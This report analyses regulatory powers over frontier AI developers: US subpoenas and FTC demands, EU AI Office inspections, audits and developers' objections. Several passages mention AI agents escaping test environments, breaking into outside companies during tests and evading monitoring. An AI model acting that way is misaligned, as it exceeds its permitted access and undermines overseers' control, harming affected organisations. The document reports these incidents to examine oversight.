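The table lists the main formal demands and investigations, with the recipients' responses or the results where these are known.

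| Date | Authority | Target | Subject | Response or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | FTC | OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI, Snap, Character.ai and others | Chatbots and children | OpenAI promised full cooperation |
| January 2026 | California | xAI | Sexual images made with Grok | Investigation opened |
| April 2026 | Florida | OpenAI | ChatGPT's role in a shooting | Criminal investigation opened |
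| 12 June 2026 | 42 attorneys general | OpenAI | Harm to users, data and business practices | OpenAI promised to engage constructively |
| August 2026 | Alabama | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI promised authorities a technical report |
| 30 September 2026 | California | OpenAI | Cybersecurity incidents and risks | Lawsuit on 16 November |
| 14 October 2026 | FTC | OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents, safeguards and privacy | FTC reportedly planned to question executives |
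| Reported 2 November 2026 | Delaware | OpenAI | Investigation after the Hugging Face attack | Investigation opened |

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in mid-October over alleged breaches of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Once a case is in court, the states can use discovery, the court process for obtaining evidence, to seek more records.

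### OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI's origin as a charity gave Delaware and California another reason to examine it. In 2025 the two states' attorneys general reviewed its plan to restructure its for-profit business. A state reviewing such a plan can ask for a continuing right to information as a condition of its approval, so that it would not need to suspect a breach each time it had a question.

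Delaware nevertheless used a subpoena after the Hugging Face attack, a year after it approved the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Perhaps the approval had not entitled Attorney General Kathy Jennings to the documents she wanted, or perhaps she preferred a demand that a court could enforce. California also relied on its ordinary subpoena power, and Bonta's press release about it does not mention the restructuring. Both states still needed ordinary investigations, whatever information rights they had obtained.

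Such rights would bind only OpenAI. The example company has no affiliated charity and has not asked either state to approve a restructuring, so an attorney general could not use such rights to learn about its unreleased model.

### The FTC's two tools

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business and practices. The FTC can use these orders to study an industry even if it does not suspect any recipient of breaking the law. When it investigates possible violations, such as unfair or deceptive practices, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. If a company does not comply with either the order or the demand, the FTC may need to ask a federal court to enforce it.

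The September 2025 orders were of the first kind and concerned chatbots that children were already using. Jacobs reports in *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm* that the FTC asked how companies designed their chatbots' personas, what safeguards they used, how they made money from users' attention and what they did with personal conversations.

Section 6(b) could be more useful for a never-released model. The FTC could order every frontier developer to report how many models its staff use internally, what they use them for and how they test them. The example company could not object that the FTC had identified no deceptive statement, because the order would not depend on one. It could still dispute the order's relevance to the FTC's work or the burden of answering it. So far, though, the FTC's 2026 inquiry has relied on civil investigative demands.

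A senior FTC official confirmed that inquiry on 30 September 2026. The agency had opened it in the summer and was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) gives the legal basis as possible unfair or deceptive acts. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action on rogue AI agents. It may be the first federal action, but Alabama's subpoena became public five weeks before the FTC's confirmation.

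Two weeks after the confirmation, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget reports that it also wanted marketing materials. Together, these documents would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The FTC confirmed the demands but declined to discuss them further, so both accounts rely on Axios and an unnamed source for the contents.

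CBS News also says that the FTC could make the companies testify "before Congress". This is probably a mistake, because witnesses answering a civil investigative demand testify to the FTC. Engadget reports only that the FTC plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives.

The FTC also plans to send demands to third parties, which Engadget describes as AI companies and CBS News, more broadly, as organisations. If they include outside testing firms, the FTC could obtain a second set of records about an incident and compare it with the developer's. This could be particularly useful for Anthropic's break-ins, which occurred during tests with an outside partner. Only the company's own staff use the example model, so the only outside records of it may be at a cloud provider.

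### Expertise, confidentiality and politics

General powers are useful when an incident does not fit the definitions in an AI law. For example, an attorney general can ask about a loss of control that injured no one, if it may have made a public claim false. The 42-state subpoena covered subjects from advertising to model design. But such broad demands can produce far more material than investigators can understand. Thousands of pages of agent logs will not help an office if nobody there can tell an ordinary error from an attempt to evade monitoring.

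New York's new AI unit may reduce this problem, although it was still hiring lawyers in November. California's attorney general can ask other state or federal agencies to assist an investigation under section 11180.5 of the California Government Code (*Investigations And Hearings*, 2007). States can also divide the work among themselves, as the 42-member coalition could. None of these arrangements gives a state the EU's express right to test a model. The closest Texas provision lets officials examine "merchandise", which might cover a model on sale but hardly fits one that its developer has never offered to anyone.

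Developers also have reason to worry about confidentiality, since an attorney general may receive details that would help a competitor or a hacker. The Texas rules on civil investigative demands are fairly strict and require a court's approval before officials present trade secrets in a case. California allows wider sharing, including with prosecutors in other states who agree to keep the information confidential, and officials can present the information in court. Sharing saves each state from repeating the same demand, but it also creates more copies of a model's security records that need protection.

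The political risk is clearest in Texas. In February 2024, Attorney General Ken Paxton's lawyers served Annunciation House, a migrant shelter in El Paso, with a request to examine and accused it of running illegal "stash houses", according to the Texas Tribune. The trial court ruled the underlying law unconstitutional, according to the opinion published by the Texas courts, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld the power in 2025. Paxton later sued Jolt, a group that registers voters, and said any organisation trying to register people who are in the country illegally must be "completely crushed". An attorney general who disliked a chatbot's political answers could send its developer the same kind of request he would use after a cyberattack.

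At the federal level, political pressure could just as easily weaken an investigation. President Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX", and Engadget notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. The FTC still sent its demands. Among the states, Marshall, a Republican, and Bonta, a Democrat, have both subpoenaed OpenAI over the same attack, so partisanship alone is a less convincing explanation for those investigations.

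## Can any regulator inspect a frontier developer on site?

The EU AI Office can enter a developer's offices in the Union, but only to check an AI system such as a chatbot, not the general-purpose model inside it. The nearest equivalent in the United States is Texas's request to examine, which lets the attorney general inspect company records on demand but not test a running model. The AI laws of California and New York give officials no right of entry. Illinois will instead require annual audits by private firms from 2028.

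### No right of entry for models

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents, obtain access to a model and ask for corrective measures, but none of them mentions premises. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), however, allows the Commission to inspect the premises of the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 gives it a similar power in competition cases, where officials often arrive without warning.

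| What officials can do | AI model (AI Act, Article 92) | AI system (AI Act, Article 75a) | Large platform (DSA, Article 69) | Competition case (Regulation 1/2003, Article 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the Union | Yes | Yes |
| Choose records on the spot and copy them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question staff during a visit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seal rooms or records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
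| Examine the technology | Yes, by testing the model | Yes, by ordering access to the system | Yes, by demanding access to algorithms | No express right to test it |

The DSA, which includes an inspection power, was already law when legislators finished the AI Act, but they did not include a similar power for general-purpose models. A court would therefore be unlikely to read a right of entry into Article 92. The DSA also allows inspections of some third parties, whereas the AI Office cannot even send an Article 91 request to the cloud company that hosts a model.

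Some frontier developers are also subject to these other laws. Google runs a search engine that the DSA covers. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful technology companies, lets inspectors demand explanations of a company's IT systems and algorithms, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5*. But under a recital of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission can use information gathered under the DSA, including through inspections, to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. The same condition applies to using information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the DSA (European Union).

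### Is access to the servers an inspection?

An Article 92 decision can require access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. For some purposes, this may be as useful as a visit. Officials connected to the servers could check whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet, which it was not in Anthropic's 2026 tests. They would probably learn more from the network settings than from walking around the data centre.

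The access is still much narrower than an inspection. The decision names the model and sets a time limit, so the company knows what officials want to see and has time to prepare. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the company must give access to the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation requires. Officials have no stated right to read managers' emails, question an engineer they happen to meet or examine another model on the same servers.

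Officials might still notice the other model. Suppose the company in the running example hosts its commercial coding model and its unreleased model on the same cluster. Officials evaluating the coding model might see from a list of running jobs that something much larger was using most of the chips. They could not test it on that basis, but they could send an Article 91 request asking what it was and whether it had helped build or test the coding model. The company could prevent this by giving officials a copy of the coding model on separate servers, if that copy was good enough for the evaluation.

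Document requests and remote access are also poor ways to check physical security. The AI Office asked in August how companies protect the buildings and equipment that house their models. A company can answer with a convincing policy even if staff routinely prop open the server-room door.

### Inspections of AI systems

The EU's AI Office can inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying model, including most chatbots sold by frontier developers. The original Article 75 of the AI Act already gave the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), those powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes on-site inspection as a new power, but the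 amendment is better understood as setting out how and where the Office can inspect.

A draft from the member states' negotiations gave inspectors powers "comparable to those found in competition law", according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The final text, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, follows that approach. It lets inspectors enter premises, examine and copy data on any medium, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection needs. The Office must tell the national authority before it inspects, but can wait until the inspection to tell the company what it is looking for.

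If a company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for a search. The judge can ask why the Office suspects a breach and can refuse a search that would be arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

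If the example company defied an inspection decision by refusing entry for 30 days, daily penalties could total about $8.2 million, on top of a fine of up to $60 million. When the Office finds a breach, it can also recover its full costs, including staff time. That could help an office with few inspectors, although the money would arrive only after they had done the work.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Digital Omnibus did not amend Articles 88 to 94, which govern model supervision, so the AI Office cannot use Article 75a to inspect a company solely because of its model.

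#### Could an inspection reach the example model?

The main obstacle is location, because the right of entry covers only premises "located in the Union" and the example company may keep its engineers, servers and records in the United States. The general market surveillance rules mention "any premises", but a recital of the Omnibus prevents the Office from using a general power to avoid the limits in Article 75a.

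Article 75a also permits "remote" inspections but does not define them, so it is unclear whether officials in Brussels may examine records on a server in California. The Office could argue that they may, because the right to examine data has no territorial limit of its own. The company could reply that a remote search of a foreign server is at least as intrusive as entering a foreign office, which the article does not allow.

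An inspection becomes more plausible if the company's Dublin office uses a tool built on the unreleased model, because the company has then put a system into service in the Union. Officials could enter the Dublin office, copy the tool's records and ask the staff what they use it for. But the Act imposes few duties for an ordinary coding tool, so the company could question the purpose of the visit.

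If the same Dublin office used the tool to screen job applicants, the AI Office would have far more to check from 2 December 2027, when the duties for that kind of high-risk system begin. Inspectors could then ask how the company had tested the tool and copy any records the Dublin staff held about the model behind it. Article 75a restricts the use of that information to the purposes of the AI Act, which include its rules on models as well as systems. The AI Office could therefore rely on a document found in Dublin when writing an Article 91 request about the company's models.

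Market surveillance authorities can also buy a sample of a product under a false identity and take it apart. An official could subscribe to a chatbot that way, but could not buy a model that its developer keeps for itself.

### What a bank examiner would find

New York assigned the RAISE Act to its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which already regularly examines the banks it charters. Even without suspecting wrongdoing, DFS examiners can request loan files they choose, question managers and check whether the controls described in a manual work in practice.

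Frontier developers will pay for the new DFS office, much as banks pay for their supervision, but the RAISE Act does not give DFS a right to examine them. DFS also has more leverage over a bank, which needs a charter to operate and could lose it if it refused to cooperate. A frontier developer needs no licence from DFS to train or use a model.

Routine examination can find problems the company itself has missed. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 internal tests last year, and in 50 of them an agent left its test environment without anyone noticing. If a regulator asked for every known incident, the developer could honestly report none. An examiner who picked 50 test logs at random would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one escape, though she would still need enough technical skill to recognise it.

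Examiners can also compare companies. If four developers block internet access during cybersecurity tests and a fifth only tells the model not to go online, an examiner who visits all five will see that the fifth is unusual. A targeted request usually starts with an incident or a suspicion, so it is more useful for explaining a known failure than for finding an unknown one.

Examination is expensive, though, and does not always work. DFS, for example, supervised Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023. Examiners who visit the same company for years may also come to share its assumptions. For AI, the harder problem is that few people can read agent logs well, and most of them work for the developers.

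### Private auditors in Illinois

Illinois has chosen private auditors over government examiners. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). It largely follows the California and New York laws in requiring published frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use.

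The Illinois law's main addition is that a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, which sells technology to public bodies, adds that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer.

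Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers the section on frontier AI frameworks, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to model risks and mitigations. DLA Piper's narrower account is probably the safest guide because it quotes the duty itself. The difference matters because an auditor who checks only the framework section might not look for incidents that the company should have reported under another section.

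On either account, the audit covers internal use, because the framework must address risks from it. To check whether the company followed its framework, an auditor would need to see the underlying risk assessments and at least some test records. That is more than any official in California or New York can see under those states' AI laws. For the example model, the auditor could compare the date staff began using it with the date the company finished its promised safety review.

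The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general also receive the results, according to Carahsoft. If the state received only the redacted report, officials would learn no more from it than the public would. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for each later one.

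Cooley (2026) sees the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work, and compares it to the audits that the DSA requires. This improves on self-reporting, but the company still writes the framework and pays the auditor. The audit would detect broken commitments more reliably than weak ones. For example, a company that promised only to "consider" the risks before using a model internally could pass with very little testing.

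The audit duty also starts late. If the example company's staff began using the model in June 2026, they would have used it for 19 months before the duty began.

### Audits in California and New York

As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compared the two states with Illinois. California's 2026 laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, still do not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Unless a developer volunteers for an audit, no auditor's report on its internal use will exist for California to obtain.

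An early text of New York's RAISE Act would have required an annual audit of each large developer's safety and security protocol. The audit would have covered internal use only as far as the protocol did. An article by Davis Wright Tremaine, which treats the audit requirement as part of the signed law, describes a redacted summary report that the developer would have published and sent to the state's homeland security division. The developer would also have had to keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Legislators had removed the audit requirement by June 2025, so a New York developer now faces an audit only if it also falls under the Illinois law.

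### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Developers offered their own substitutes for inspection in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working alongside staff could see models long before release, or models that are never released. The idea resembles US bank supervision, in which federal regulators have long kept examiners permanently at the largest banks.

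Unlike a bank, which cannot send its examiners away, a developer that invites evaluators can decide which models they see, what they may publish and when they must leave. For example, the terms of METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack left out OpenAI's safeguards.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A regulator therefore cannot use the accord to make a company appoint or change an auditor, or include an internal model in the audit.

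Regulators can still use their ordinary powers to obtain documents that a voluntary evaluation has produced. The FTC or a state attorney general could subpoena an evaluator's report in an investigation of a company's safety claims, and the AI Office could request findings about a model sold in Europe. A company that told customers outside evaluators checked all its models, but hid one from the evaluators, might also have deceived those customers. If the company openly ended the evaluations instead, a regulator would have no promise to enforce and no new reports to request.

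## On what grounds can a developer resist a demand?

A developer can seldom defeat a demand for information outright, but it can often reduce what it has to hand over. Contesting a demand is riskier in the EU, where the European Commission can fine a provider without going to court first.

### Is the information necessary?

The AI Office's powers are only four months old, so the best guide to Article 91 is competition law, under which the Commission has demanded documents for decades. In competition cases the courts interpret a different regulation, but they rely on general principles of EU law that should also protect model providers.

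In *SEP* (1994), the Court of Justice held that information is necessary if the European Commission can reasonably suppose, when it asks, that the answer will help it decide whether an infringement took place. This test is easy to meet. The chipmaker Qualcomm argued that a 2017 request in a pricing case was disproportionate because answering it took too much work. The General Court rejected the argument in 2019, as did the Court of Justice in 2021. A developer therefore needs to show that officials don't need the information, not just that it is tedious to collect.

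Companies have had more success challenging requests that the Commission did not adequately explain. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely, even though its first inspections had taken place more than two years earlier. The Court accepts that officials know less at the start of an investigation, so the AI Office's general letters of August 2026 would be harder to attack on this ground than an equally general letter sent to the same companies in 2028.

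A provider could also object that a question concerns a model in testing, which the AI Act may not cover. Asking fewer questions would not resolve that dispute, because it is about the AI Office's authority.

### Lawyers' advice and admissions

EU law protects a company's communications with its lawyers only if they concern its rights of defence and the lawyer is independent and qualified in Europe. In *Akzo* (2010), the Court of Justice refused to protect emails between a manager and the company's in-house lawyer, even though the lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar. It reasoned that an employee cannot be as independent of the company as an outside lawyer. Critics argue that managers will be less candid with in-house lawyers if officials can read the advice.

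The rule matters for US developers, whose in-house lawyers often lead the review after an incident. In the United States, legal privilege can cover in-house lawyers too, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn* (1981). An in-house lawyer's memo on an escaped agent could therefore be privileged in California but available to the AI Office. On a strict reading of the EU cases, the AI Office could also obtain advice from an outside lawyer in San Francisco, unless that lawyer was qualified in Europe too. Privilege protects the advice and not the underlying facts, so sending activity logs to a lawyer does not shield them in either place.

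Companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a chemical company had to supply facts and existing documents, even if they helped prove a breach, but did not have to admit the breach. The Court struck out questions about the purpose of certain measures because the answers would have amounted to a confession.

The AI Office can ask how many times a model left its test environment, who approved the test and what the risk assessment said. It probably can't ask, "Why did you fail to assess this risk properly?", because answering would mean admitting wrongdoing. Officials can usually avoid this problem by rewording the question. Companies have even less protection in the US, where corporations cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

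### Trade secrets

A company can seldom refuse to hand over information because it is a trade secret, but it can demand careful handling. In *SEP*, a Dutch electricity company resisted giving the Commission a gas contract because it feared that officials would pass it to the Dutch state, which had an interest in a rival supplier. The Court required the company to hand over the contract. It also held that before the Commission passes on such a document, it must give the company a chance to challenge that decision.

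Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to ask only for data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can make a company mark its secrets, justify its confidentiality claims document by document and provide a redacted version. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

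If the Commission decides to disclose something the company considers secret, it must tell the company and allow a week for objections. It can override an objection by issuing a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosure, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene. The outside lawyers and experts who see unredacted files must tell the Commission if they join a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end.

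### Asking the EU courts to intervene

A provider has two months, plus ten days, to ask the General Court to annul a binding act of the Commission. A demand for access to a model clearly qualifies, because the implementing regulation calls it a decision. It is less certain that an Article 91 request qualifies. In competition law, the Commission can send either a simple request, which a company may ignore, or a binding decision, which it can challenge. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request. But since the provider must answer it and risks a fine for refusing, a court would probably review it.

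Suing does not suspend the demand. The provider must separately ask for an interim order suspending it and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. It would have a strong argument if the Commission wanted a copy of the model's weights, since no judgment could undo the theft of that copy. The argument would be much weaker for a list of incidents, because the Commission can return or ignore documents it should not have received.

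### Relevance and burden in the United States

US courts apply a similarly generous test. In *Oklahoma Press* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas for their wage records, and in *Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers refused to report to the FTC on their compliance with an earlier order. The US Supreme Court sided with the government both times and set the three conditions that California's Supreme Court later adopted in *Brovelli*. The agency must have authority for the inquiry, its demand must be reasonably definite, and the information it seeks must be reasonably relevant.

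A company can also argue that a demand is too burdensome, but the federal appeals court in Washington held in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) that the company must show compliance would seriously disrupt its normal business. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would struggle to prove this for most requests. The argument is more useful in negotiation, because investigators don't want millions of irrelevant files either.

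The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, also entitles companies to some form of review before they comply. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a rule that let police demand their guest registers and arrest them on the spot for refusing. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first.

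Ordinary subpoenas already meet the requirement that a company be able to seek a court's protection before it complies, since the agency has to go to court to enforce them. Texas's request to examine was more vulnerable to challenge because managers must grant access "immediately". The Texas Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 by reading the state's court rules as allowing a company to seek that protection first. A developer that received one would therefore be wiser to go to court at once than to ignore it.

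### Free speech and retaliation

Developers could argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act violate the First Amendment by making them speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. A developer could say that an opinion about catastrophic risk is just as contestable as an opinion about what counts as hate speech or disinformation.

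The states' best reply is that a safety framework describes the hazards of a company's own products, and courts allow governments to require such factual disclosures. The company also writes the framework itself. The speech argument is even weaker against a subpoena for existing test results, because complying does not require anyone to express an opinion.

Retaliation is a more promising objection when an official has attacked a company's views. *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (Edwards and Henderson, 2025) arose after a media watchdog reported that advertisements on the social network X appeared beside antisemitic posts. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the group "radical" and demanded records of its funding, its reporting and its contacts with X employees. A federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the demand. Courts had also blocked a similar demand from Missouri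 by late 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025). Media Matters has made the same argument against an FTC demand of May 2025, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

The Texas case is a limited precedent because Paxton did not dispute that his investigation was retaliatory, and most officials would. If an attorney general investigated a developer a week after its chief executive criticised the governor, the timing would look suspicious. But if the developer's agents had also just broken into three companies, the attorney general could argue that the break-ins would have led to the same subpoena anyway.

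*First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) makes it easier to bring such claims in federal court. In 2023, New Jersey's attorney general demanded donors' names, addresses and employers from a religious non-profit that counsels pregnant women. Lower courts dismissed the group's case as premature because no state court had ordered it to comply. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 29 April 2026, holding that the demand itself could deter donors from supporting the group.

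The Court ruled only on the right to sue (King & Spalding, *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026). It did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. The group filed an amended complaint in June (Alliance Defending Freedom, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026).

AI developers can use *First Choice* most easily against a subpoena that asks about protected relationships, such as their staff's dealings with campaign groups. They could then go to federal court without waiting for the enforcement hearing, which is otherwise the only place California law lets them test an objection. King & Spalding adds that a federal court may be more open to a company's objections, and less familiar to the state agency than its own state's courts. The case helps developers much less against a demand for test logs, because that demand concerns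 how a product behaves rather than who supports the company.

### Companies in another state

A state court cannot enforce a subpoena against a company over which it has no jurisdiction. Courts in the states where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters can hear almost any case against it. For many AI developers, those states are Delaware and California. Courts in other states can hear only disputes that relate to the company's activities there.

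Suppose Alabama's attorney general investigates the company in the running example. The company sells chatbots to people in Alabama, so a court there could probably make it answer questions about promises it made to them. If the attorney general asked about a model that only engineers in California use, the company could object that the model had nothing to do with its business in Alabama. The objection would fail if the company's promises to customers also covered that model.

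An attorney general who sends demands out of state can have to defend them there. Media Matters, which had no significant ties to Texas, sued Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton in Washington, D.C., where he had sent a process server with the demand. The appeals court held that sending the process server was enough for the case to proceed there. The ruling concerns jurisdiction over the attorney general, so it does not settle when Texas can investigate a company based elsewhere.

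### Can federal law displace the state powers?

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court.

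No suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known by early December 2026, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had called both "prime targets" for a federal challenge. One likely argument is that the laws burden trade between states, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork produced elsewhere. The argument would probably be stronger against SB 53, because the RAISE Act covers only models with a connection to New York.

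The federal government has pressured states in other ways. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a bill much like SB 53 died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FTC voted in July to seek comments on a policy statement that treats some state AI laws as preempted, but courts would not have to follow it.

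Congress is the more serious threat to the state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would prevent states from adding to developers' duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with two of those subjects. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) sets out the industry's argument for a single national standard. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that figure rests on its own assumptions about faster AI adoption.

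A better argument is that several states ask for the same facts in different forms and by different deadlines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel as CCIA that Congress could solve this by matching the strongest state protections. The bill is moving in that direction. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it, proposed in November that it override only weaker state laws. If it required incident reports within five days, for example, it could override California's 15-day deadline but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place.

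*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, and that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Complete preemption therefore looks less likely than it did a year ago, although President Trump could still veto the bill.

Even the July version of the bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so an attorney general could still subpoena a developer over a false safety claim. But without SB 53, California's attorney general would lose his best way to obtain an unreleased model's risk assessments, because he would have none of the law's summaries to check.

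Congress could also restrict state subpoenas themselves. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks under state law but could not use his own subpoenas to investigate them, because federal banking law barred states from that kind of supervision. The published descriptions of the FRONTIER Act don't suggest a similar rule for AI developers.

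### Could the regulator's copy leak?

Developers have good reason to worry about the security of what they hand over to regulators. In 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and later leaked documents about Pfizer's Covid vaccine. In 2016, other hackers stole unpublished company results from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders profited from them. The theft of a model's weights could be far worse, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards and the developer could not recall it.

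The security objection is strongest against an EU evaluation, since the state filing duties do not require weights. Testing on the developer's own servers avoids creating another copy of the weights, but it does not reduce the risk of disclosing written material, such as a list of the company's security weaknesses. The regimes protect that material in different ways.

| Regime | Main protection | Main weakness |
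|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A duty to secure the data and delete it after use; outside experts must follow security protocols | The Commission is still building its own secure test environments |
| California SB 53 | The public cannot request incident reports or risk summaries | The state can share incident reports with other agencies |
| New York RAISE Act | A secure channel for filing risk summaries | The state can pass incident reports and summaries to other governments |
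| California subpoena | An official who reveals the material without authority commits a crime | Prosecutors elsewhere can receive copies, and lawyers can use the material in court |
| FTC demand | The public cannot obtain the documents under freedom of information law | Congress and other law enforcement agencies can still obtain them |

A developer can ask for further protection in an individual case. When Facebook resisted a Commission request in 2020, the president of the General Court required documents containing sensitive personal information to be placed in a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them while Facebook's lawyers watched. A developer could propose the same arrangement for files that would help someone attack its systems.

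### A request for all internal evaluation logs

Suppose the example company kept logs of 2 million test runs over the past six months, covering both its commercial models and its unreleased model. The AI Office and California's attorney general each ask for all the logs after security researchers report that the company's commercial coding model can break into hospital networks. If a lawyer needed three minutes to check each log for privileged advice and customer data, the review would take 100,000 hours, about a year's work for 50 lawyers.

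In the EU, the company should first ask which duty the request concerns. If it is the duty to assess cybersecurity risks, logs of French grammar tests are unnecessary. The AI Office would probably narrow its request to the 30,000 logs of cybersecurity tests on the coding model. If the company had used the unreleased model to grade those tests, the Office could also ask for the grading logs, but probably not for that model's other logs.

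In California, the company would negotiate with the attorney general's staff before either side went to court. The staff could agree to the same cybersecurity-only limit but insist on including the unreleased model, because SB 53 covers risks from internal use. If that model added 20,000 cybersecurity logs, the narrowed demand would cover 50,000.

Both authorities could then ask for an index of the logs and choose which to read in full. The company might offer only the runs its own monitoring had flagged, but investigators should also insist on a random sample of the others, since the monitoring may have missed something.

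| | AI Office | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity logs within the request | 30,000, plus any in which the unreleased model graded those tests | 50,000, including those of the unreleased model |
| First delivery | An index, 300 flagged logs and 700 chosen at random | An index, 500 flagged logs and 500 chosen at random |
| In-house lawyers' notes | The company probably has to hand them over if they are relevant | The company can withhold privileged advice |
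| Passwords and details of security weaknesses | Redacted, or shown in a data room | Redacted, or shown under a confidentiality agreement |
| If they cannot agree | The company can sue, but risks a fine if it doesn't answer in the meantime | The attorney general asks a judge to order compliance |

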